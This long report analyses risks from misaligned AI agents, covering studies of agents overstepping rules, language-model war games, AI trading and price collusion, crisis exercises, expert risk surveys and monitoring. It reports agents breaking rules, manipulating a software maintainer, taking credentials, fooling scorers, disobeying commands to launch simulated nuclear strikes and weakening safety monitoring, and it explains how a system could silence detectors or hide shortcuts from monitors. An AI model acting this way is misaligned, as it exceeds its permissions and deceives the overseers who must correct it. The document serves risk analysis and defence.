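Suppose agents complete a million tasks a day and overstep in 1% of them. That is 10,000 oversteps a day, most of them probably no worse than a deleted file. If one in 100,000 alarms an army, a bank or a hospital, then

alarming events per day = 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.1

or one every ten days. Tests estimate the second number, the rate of overstepping. Nobody has measured the third, which depends on what agents can reach and how institutions react. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even at a constant rate, because more capable models may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. A developer that halved the rate of overstepping would still face more alarming events if each overstep became three times as likely to cause one.

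Testing cannot easily rule out such rare events. If a model completes N runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at the 95% confidence level. In this example, an alarming event happens once in 10 million tasks, so ruling out a rate that high would take about 30 million runs without a failure.

The 1% figure may be too high for everyday work, because test designers look for situations where cheating is possible and rewarded, while many real tasks offer no useful shortcut. But real tasks also vary far more than 25 scenarios do, and some will reward cheating in ways that no tester has thought of.

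### War games played by language models

Several research teams have put models in charge of simulated countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model controlled all eight invented countries in each simulation, which covered 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three situations and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

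All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated later. Escalation sometimes rose by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern that the researchers could predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of those taken by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

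One of the three situations began with a cyberattack, which a misaligned agent might cause. This made little difference compared with a neutral start, as two of the four safety-trained models escalated more and two escalated less, mostly within the margin of error. But the scenario described one country attacking another, so it didn't test whether the models could identify the attacker.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models played a wargame about a crisis between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, and three models each simulated whole teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 matched the experts on only 10 actions, and GPT-4o on 9.

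The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon select targets. The clearest weakness was the "farcical harmony" of the simulated teams' discussions, and it made no significant difference whether the players were described to the model as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Real teams include people who object, a safeguard that is missing when a model simulates agreement. In several nuclear false alarms, somebody's doubts helped to prevent a dangerous response.

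Halfway through the game, the AI weapon misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate, and others faced one that wanted to preserve the status quo. China's stance changed the choices of both the experts and the models, which fits Schelling's view that decisions after an accident matter more than the accident. However, the experts played the side whose weapon had misfired, so the game shows little about how the victims of such an accident would respond.

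In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

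GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other two models, but with a deadline it won six games out of eight. Its typical peak on Payne's 1,000-point scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat to attack the enemy's homeland). This resembles the choice between acting now and waiting, because a losing side gains nothing by waiting when its time is about to run out. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

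### Why the results differ so much

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough won, so a model that made a concession would normally have moved closer to defeat. Real leaders can also lose by conceding, but a nuclear war would destroy the country they live in.

A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the game's rule for simulating accidents, which randomly replaced some nuclear-level choices with more extreme ones, never milder ones. These replacements happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The post also notes that no model chose tactical nuclear weapons or anything worse in more than about 11% of its actions.

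That figure is compatible with nuclear use in 95% of games. An average game contained about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.9³¹ = 96%

The accident rule is still useful because only the side whose move went wrong knew it was an accident. A government whose AI agent has broken into a rival's network would be in a similar position. The models did not always try to reassure the other side. Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

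In a much larger study with no opponent, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 situations written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threats much more often, 8% to 22% of the time.

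Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use when answering a single question, but in Payne's games with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further every time. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the situation, which in Payne's games included an opponent, a score, a history of earlier moves and a limited number of turns.

| Study | What the models did | Nuclear use | What shaped the result |
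|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Ran eight countries for 14 simulated days | 0% to 0.2% of actions, or about 7% without safety training | The countries began with conflicting goals |
| Payne | Led two rival powers for up to 40 turns | 95% of games, but at most about 11% of any model's actions | Escalation gained territory |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answered single questions with fixed options | Less than 2% of answers | There was no opponent, and answers had no consequences |

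Even a small chance that a model will recommend nuclear use at each decision can add up over a long crisis. If the chance were 2% per decision, the model would have a 47% chance of recommending it at least once in 31 decisions. At 0.2%, the figure would be 6%. These calculations assume that each decision is independent, which is unlikely, because a model that has held back ten times may be less likely to recommend a strike on the eleventh. But a test with only one question per crisis cannot measure how the risk builds up over repeated decisions.

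The option lists may also make models look more aggressive than they are. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation. Across all topics, many of the alternatives the models proposed combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one included a nuclear element.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about language models, not about human leaders. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because published writing on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve and contains much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their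 doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn the threats without the doubts. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because developers do not disclose exactly what they train their models on.

### Whether people would follow the advice

A model's advice could usually do harm only if an official accepted it. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials with too much information to process might approve recommendations with very little thought, leaving the model effectively in charge.

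The largest relevant experiment on people is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore make staff more trusting without making them better at noticing mistakes. However, the participants were members of the public and faced no consequences for wrong answers.

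Security expertise may not be enough either. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was much less accurate, but this had no significant effect on the experts' choices. If officials give little weight to a system's reliability, publishing its error rate will not protect them from its errors.

The advice may be less stable than it appears. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same question about escalation agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers but not in others. An official who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and no sign of this disagreement.

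Users can easily check whether a model's advice is consistent by asking the same question several times. If a model recommends a nuclear threat or strike in 20% of its answers to a question, there is a 67% chance that five answers will include at least one that does and at least one that doesn't. But consistent advice can still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

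The way models explain themselves could also mislead officials. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and choices as students playing four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time.

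All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, and the students also escalated somewhat. But the models' explanations emphasised stability, coordination and reducing risk, so an official who read only the explanation might not notice how severe the recommended action was. The experiment did not directly test whether officials would miss this, and more severe actions may have been reasonable as the crises developed.

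Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some of the questions they gave the models, stating that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4.2 for GPT-5.2, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models. A faulty warning system that exaggerated a threat could therefore distort a model's advice as well as an officer's judgment, and the officer might treat the advice as an independent opinion. The choice of country had a larger effect than the added sentences, with the share averaging 31% across all models when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

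### Language models as traders

Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI traders create bubbles, in which prices rise far above what an asset is worth. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), bubbles formed in a market made up entirely of AI agents. The agents' explanations included buying because prices were rising and staying in the market to profit while the bubble lasted. Prompts that discouraged particular biases made the bubbles significantly smaller.

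*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a different result from a type of market known to produce bubbles among human traders. The models mostly kept prices close to the asset's real value. The researchers tested markets where every trader used the same model, and a mixed market of 24 traders where four used each of six models. The two studies used different models and prompts, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

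Herding occurs when traders copy the crowd and ignore their own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information than people had, which suggests that AI advice might make some bubbles less likely. But when the models were explicitly instructed to maximise profit, as a trading firm would probably instruct its agents, they could be led to follow the crowd in cases where doing so was rational.

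*Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes TwinMarket, a simulation that combines AI investors with a news system and a social network. The simulation reproduced booms, busts and crashes set off by information. Its designers used the agents to imitate human habits such as overconfidence and herding, so the crashes are not evidence that language models would behave this way on their own.

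Traders can also sell at the same time without copying each other. Suppose 100 AI traders see a false headline, and each has a 10% chance of believing it and selling. If their mistakes are independent, about ten will sell, and the chance that 50 or more will is negligible. If they all use the same model and make the same mistake, there is a 10% chance that all 100 sell, and otherwise none do. The average number of sellers is ten in both cases, but only the second case can cause a crash. An experiment that measures only whether agents copy each other would not detect this risk.

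Agents may also learn to cooperate against everyone else. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices for competing companies. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the instructions affected how high the prices went. Such tacit collusion requires no agreement or messages, so searching for secret messages between agents, like those on the message board in the Hugging Face case, will not reveal every kind of coordination. The study concerned the prices of goods rather than shares, and high prices are not a catastrophe.

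None of these experiments reproduces the speed of the 2010 flash crash. *Dissecting AI Trading* used a call auction, which collects orders and then matches them all at one price. The 2010 feedback loop, in which a selling program set its pace according to trading volume, cannot run within one round of such an auction because everyone has to wait for the price. This wait is a safeguard that real markets mostly lack during the day.

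### What carries over to real institutions

Escalation in a war game does not necessarily show misalignment, because most of these experiments told models to act for a country with rivals and ambitions. A model that then recommended a threat may have been following its instructions, even if the advice was terrible. Disobedience is closer to misalignment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. War games are still relevant to harm from misaligned AI, because an obedient adviser could worsen a crisis that a misaligned agent had started.

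If models suspect they are being tested, this could distort the two kinds of experiment in opposite directions. An agent that suspects a safety test may follow the rules more carefully than it would at work, so the measured rate of overstepping would be too low. A model that treats a war as a game may use nuclear weapons more freely than it would if it thought the war was real, so the measured rate of nuclear use would be too high. Rivera and colleagues did not tell the models that they were in a simulation, but an invented world with countries named after colours is easy to recognise as one.

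The experiments on overstepping match real events most closely. In both the experiments and the real events, agents broke rules to finish tasks, sometimes after recognising that the rules applied. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of hacking ability, and AISI also found its cases of cheating in such tests, so the two sets of evidence are less independent than they seem. A better comparison is between Gray Swan's test, in which an agent damaged shared storage, and the Amazon outage involving Kiro, because both agents had ordinary tasks.

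Payne's models used nuclear weapons in almost every war game, but no country has used them since 1945, despite several severe crises. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders such as Kennedy and Khrushchev, but also notes that 80 years without nuclear use could partly be luck. When India accidentally launched a missile in 2022, Pakistan could wait for an explanation without losing anything, and it did not retaliate. In Payne's game, a model that held back while its opponent escalated lost territory the same turn.

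These experiments also don't test how people identify who was responsible for an act, which is the step that matters most for misattribution. In the war games, the players knew which country had acted, even if they did not know whether it had meant to. In the tests of agents, the researchers knew that an AI was responsible. Researchers could combine the two by giving teams of experts an unexplained intrusion during a crisis, with an AI agent as the hidden cause and a rival state as the obvious suspect. They could measure how many teams blamed the rival, how long the teams waited before acting, and whether a message from the agent's developer changed their minds.

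## Crisis exercises and expert estimates

In spring 2025, the research institute RAND began asking groups of officials and analysts to respond to a simulated cyberattack without telling them that AI agents were behind it. People made the decisions in this exercise, unlike in the war games played by language models.

### An attack with no known culprit

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which RAND called "Robot Insurgency". The exercise used RAND's "Day After" method. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, the method began with studies of nuclear proliferation, and RAND applied it to information warfare in 1995. In each two-hour run, the players acted as the American president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser asked them what the president should do.

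In the first turn, players learned that an attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and American intelligence could not identify the attacker. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. Nobody knew what the agents wanted, and the agents did not communicate.

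The first turn is more relevant to a partly capable system. By the second turn, the agents had spread so far that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, a situation closer to takeover.

Fifty people played, including 17 current or former government officials. Eleven of those officials were in the same run, while another run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The results therefore show what policy analysts would recommend at least as much as what governments would do.

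### How the suspect changed the response

Players in every run debated who was responsible, and particularly whether China was involved. Their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
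| AI agents acting on their own | Quickly lock down networks around the world | Essential partner |

The players saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help secure the world's networks. A mistake about the culprit would therefore waste time and could also make an opponent of China, the country whose help mattered most.

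A simple calculation shows how sure leaders should be before they confront a suspect. Let p be the chance that the suspect is guilty, W the harm from confronting it wrongly, and M the harm from failing to confront it if it is guilty. Confrontation is the better choice only when (1 − p)W is less than pM, or

p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful confrontation would do four times as much harm as a missed one, leaders should be more than 80% sure before acting. If both mistakes would be equally harmful, 50% is enough.

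Players also looked for measures that would help regardless of who was responsible. They suggested better defending infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses, but some could do harm. A hospital might depend on an isolated data centre, and a rival might see sudden work on military communications as preparation for war.

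When players were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones. Uncertainty had a different effect in wargames about deadly cyberattacks by human attackers, which Harding and Dickson ran with American policymakers for the think tank CSIS. Their report, *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (reproduced in The Republic of Agora, 2025), found that doubt about whether a government was responsible made responses slower and more tentative. One remark from the games was "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action."

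In the same crisis, doubt about the culprit could delay retaliation while fear of another attack speeds up shutdowns and military precautions. The delay would reduce the danger of punishing an innocent country, but the haste would increase the danger of a harmful overreaction at home. War could still break out, since the other side could misread the military precautions.

The RAND exercise could not test that last possibility, because all the players were on the American side. The players also learned with complete certainty who the culprit was after a week, whereas in the Hugging Face case, identifying the culprit took nine days and the cooperation of both companies. Smith and colleagues don't report how many groups wanted to confront China in the first turn, or whether doing so would have prevented cooperation in the second.

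### Missing plans and unclear authority

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect important infrastructure, but they doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors. They also didn't know how much harm the shutdowns would do. In two runs, players discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

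Players in every run also wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis, for discussing AI agents that were out of control. Such a channel could help keep a government from being wrongly blamed for an AI's actions, but a guilty government might also use it to falsely blame an AI. The channel would be more useful if both sides had already agreed what evidence to exchange.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a second exercise on loss of control, held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Some players represented American agencies such as the CIA, and others foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. Later they saw signs of foreign interference and of a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people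 at most intellectual tasks).

This design is better suited to studying misattribution, because the evidence stayed ambiguous and China had its own players. However, the institute did not publish counts of the players or their decisions. Its most concrete finding is attendee Peter Huang's remark that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every such crisis.

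Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. The fictional government had funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure.

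These exercises concerned misuse, but a government facing a misaligned agent would have the same problems. An exercise before WannaCry might have revealed the confusion over who should lead the NHS response.

### Why exercises give no probabilities

RAND has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Even thousands of runs would not show how likely a real attack is, because the designers decide that an attack happens in the simulation. Girven, a RAND researcher, writes that "The goal is not prediction but preparedness".

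Four runs are also too few to show how often officials would react in a particular way. Even if the groups were a random sample and all four made the same recommendation, the true share of groups that would make it could still be as low as 47%, because at that share all four would make it about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). The groups were not a random sample, since RAND mostly invited people who already worked on AI or national security. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

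The scenario also influences which preparations seem most urgent. Players facing an unexplained cyberattack emphasised attribution. Another report titled *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic from an AI-generated virus and gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Both recommendations are sensible, but the exercises cannot show which deserves more money.

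In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) discusses AI companies' rehearsals for a catastrophic cyberattack and criticises the news media for treating "the scenario itself as evidence of threat". He sees the same pattern in thirty years of warnings about cyber disasters. This is a good objection to using exercises as forecasts, but exercises can still reveal missing plans, just as a fire drill can reveal a locked exit however unlikely a fire is.

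RAND plans to repeat its scenario with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly or assuming better protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether faster attribution leads to different decisions. Adding versions in which the AI can be contained would be even more informative. A Canadian workshop in March 2025 had a similar gap. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that about 30 participants considered five possible futures for 2030. The one about uncontrollable AI assumed a superintelligence that threatened humanity's existence, rather than a weaker system that people could stop.

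### What 272 experts expected

Researchers have to ask people for probabilities to estimate how likely large harms are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare AI risks this way. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025.

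For each risk in their own area, experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm went beyond this, up to a million deaths or a loss of $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or equivalent harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm from four of the 24 risks.

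| Risk | With current practices | With "pragmatic mitigations" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The 21.5% estimate for "dangerous capabilities" covers any mass harm from AI abilities such as deception or hacking, whether caused by a criminal, a misaligned system or a malfunction. It is therefore not the chance that a misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe. The misalignment category is closer to this report's subject, but it also includes systems that successfully seize power. The categories overlap, so adding their percentages would count some catastrophes twice.

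To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a misaligned system that people eventually stopped, we would also need to know what fraction of these catastrophes would begin with misalignment and what fraction of those would end with humans back in control. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for either fraction. If they were 10% and 50%, the 21.5% would include only about a 1% chance of such a catastrophe. If they were 50% and 90%, the chance would be about 10%.

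The catastrophic level also leaves out most of the range that matters here. Fifty deaths, the threshold in California's law, would only count as substantial, and the law's $1 billion in damage would count as severe. The published averages allow a rough estimate for these lower levels. On a scale where 3 is substantial, 4 is severe and 5 is catastrophic, dangerous capabilities scored 3.49. With 21.5% of the probability at level 5, the rest must average

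(3.49 − 0.215 × 5) / 0.785 = 3.08

For that average to hold, between 6 and 54 of the remaining 78.5 percentage points must be at the severe level. The experts' average probability of severe or catastrophic harm was therefore between about 27% and 76%. Even 27% is high, although a financial loss of $100 million is enough to count as severe.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

The average estimate of 21.5% has an uncertainty range of 16.9% to 26.4%, but individual experts differed much more than that. The average would be the same if every expert gave a similar answer or if a quarter of them said 71% and the rest said 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, which have no historical record on which to base an estimate.

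The experts were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Each rated only risks in their own areas, and 120 of the 272 experts included dangerous capabilities among those areas. People who choose to study a risk, and then to answer a survey about it, may be more worried than others who know the subject equally well.

The effect of "pragmatic mitigations" is even harder to interpret. The experts were told only that organisations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", so each may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% shows that they thought much of the danger was avoidable, but not which measures would avoid it or whether they had in mind safer models, better protected hospitals or calmer governments.

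The experts saw national security as one of the most vulnerable sectors. One described it as "a domain where AI failures could trigger cascading geopolitical consequences", the kind of harm RAND's players feared. But the study gives no separate probability for this harm.

### Catastrophe without extinction

A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much the definition of disaster matters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, about threats to humanity. It asked separately about extinction and about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people.

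The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a rough chance of a catastrophe that humanity survives, which is 9% for the experts and 1.75% for the superforecasters. That is about three quarters of the experts' total chance of catastrophe and four fifths of the superforecasters', so both groups thought humanity would probably survive a catastrophe caused by AI.

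This gap, however, gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for harm short of takeover. It would include a takeover in which AI did not kill everyone, as well as a catastrophe that terrorists caused with AI. It also excludes every disaster with fewer than 800 million deaths, including most of the disasters that a false alarm, a blackout or a limited war could cause.

The two studies' near-term estimates appear to differ widely. As Saeri and colleagues note, forecasts from such tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the difference from their own figures must come from the definitions, since the tournament definition of a catastrophe requires 800 times as many deaths and excludes purely financial losses. Some of it probably also comes from who was asked, since the tournament's experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as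 its superforecasters did when answering the same question.

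## How to detect a misaligned system in time

Dangerous events are rare, so most alarms about them will be false even if the detector is very good.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system has a one in a million chance, in any given hour, of doing something that could start a catastrophe. A detector catches 99% of these events and raises a false alarm in one hour in 10,000. Over 100 million hours there will be about 100 real events, of which the detector catches 99. It will also raise about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

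99 / (99 + 10,000) = 1%

At a single site, staff would see a false alarm about every 14 months and a real event about once in 114 years, so most would never see a real one in their careers.

Now add a second detector that is just as accurate and fully independent, and count only the hours when both raise an alarm. Together they catch 99% of 99% of the real events, or about 98. Both raise a false alarm in the same hour only once in 10,000 × 10,000 hours, which is once in the whole period. The share becomes

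98 / (98 + 1) = 99%

The price is one more missed event in every hundred. But suppose one false alarm in ten has a cause that trips both detectors, such as a power fault or a bad software update. Then 1,000 of the 10,000 false alarms appear on both, and the share falls to

98 / (98 + 1,000 + 1) = 9%

To keep joint alarms 90% reliable, no more than about one false alarm in 1,000 could have a shared cause.

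A misaligned system that can reach both detectors is such a cause, because it could set off both or silence both. Waiting for two alarms makes hiding easier, since the system has to silence only one detector. If responders act on either alarm, the system has to silence both, but there will be about 20,000 false alarms for every 100 real events, and only 0.5% of alarms will be right. It makes sense to use both rules, with one alarm enough to start an investigation, and any costly or irreversible step requiring confirmation from a source the system cannot affect, as the satellites and radars provided in 1979 and 1980.

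These figures apply to events that could start a catastrophe, but ordinary rule-breaking is far more common, at least in some tests. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a hacking challenge that Britain's AISI ran 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These included an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to manipulate a project's maintainer into giving approval.

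At that rate, more than 99% of the first detector's alarms would be correct if it flagged one innocent run in 10,000. The real false alarm rate would be higher, because permitted hacking looks a lot like forbidden hacking. Even if the detector flagged one innocent run in 50, about 80% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm during a hacking test could therefore be more likely real than false, the opposite of what OpenAI's on-call staff may have assumed in June 2026.

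### What to watch for

The agents in AISI's challenge never escaped from their test environment. Bhushan explains that they could do more than they were authorized to do, and considers this much harder to catch than an escape. A detector that monitors only the environment's boundary would have raised no alarm. Detecting unauthorized actions requires comparing each action with what the task allows, which someone must first have written down clearly.

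For longer-term warning, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours that would in theory signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented evidence that the behaviour is happening. It proposes seven indicators. The last column of the table lists places where investigators might look for each.

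| Indicator | What the system does | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues other goals while appearing aligned | Patterns across many tasks, rarely in one action |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get around human control | Messages to people and to other agents |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstating or omitting facts | Differences between its reports and the activity logs |
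| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Changes to shutdown scripts, or unexplained copies |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions or human help beyond its limits | Login, payment and network records |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation | Finished tasks that nobody is happy with |
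| Drift | Gradually loses its alignment while in use | Comparisons with its own earlier behaviour |

Scheming is the most worrying of these behaviours and the hardest to detect. Unauthorised access is the most useful for catching a partly capable system early, because it leaves records outside the AI and investigators can recognise it without knowing the system's goals.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose five warning levels above Level 0, which is normal operation. At Level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. At Level 2, isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies point to the same indicator. At Level 3, incidents show a consistent pattern across deployments. At Level 4, there are widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed, corrections do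 not work and the harm is large-scale.

The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents entered a real company's systems. They also took credentials, coordinated with one another and practised fooling a scorer, so three indicators arguably appeared in one case, which is a sign of Level 4. A duty officer could not use the levels to decide what to do that night. The levels are better suited to helping a minister judge whether the general situation is getting worse.

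The seven indicators also describe the AI and not the institutions around it. An agent that its developer shut down within an hour might still have provoked a military alert, and none of the indicators would pick that up. Detecting that kind of harm would also require watching for signs such as several organisations losing the same service at once, emergency staff being unable to reach each other, or a government blaming a rival for an unexplained intrusion.

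### What monitoring can miss

After agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, AI companies quickly tightened restrictions on them. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that people cannot contain AI behavior they cannot see. The journalist Derek Johnson reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred that summer. This is a guess, but it supports Verma's point because insiders cannot rule it out.

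A company can estimate how many incidents it misses by searching the same records twice with different methods. Suppose human reviewers find 20 incidents, an AI monitor finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The monitor found half of the reviewers' incidents, so it probably finds about half of all incidents, which puts the total at 60. The two lists contain 40 different incidents, so about 20 remain undiscovered. If the reviewers and the monitor tend to overlook the same things, the true number is higher.

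Few companies could rely on human reviewers for much of this work. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluator METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers depend almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. A monitor built on the same model as the agent, or on a similar one, may share its blind spots and fail when the agent does.

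Monitors can read what a model writes while it works through a problem, but training can make this evidence unreliable. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever it mentions taking a shortcut. The model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it may take just as many and stop mentioning them. In the second case, the monitor would miss more shortcuts while its results appeared to improve. Good behaviour in tests before release is also weaker evidence when the model identifies the situation as a likely test.

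Researchers can also look at the activity inside a model instead of its words, but this is difficult too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues explain that a model spreads overlapping concepts across many artificial neurons, the small units that make up the model, instead of keeping each concept in its own neuron. Researchers who examine neurons one at a time can therefore miss what the model represents.

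Monitoring is still useful despite these weaknesses, because different methods have different ones. A model that leaves a shortcut out of its written reasoning still has to log in somewhere or send data over a network. The most valuable record is one the agent cannot change, kept on a separate system by people who do not report to the team running the test. This protection matters because OpenAI's agents have already weakened the company's safety monitoring after misreading routine instructions.

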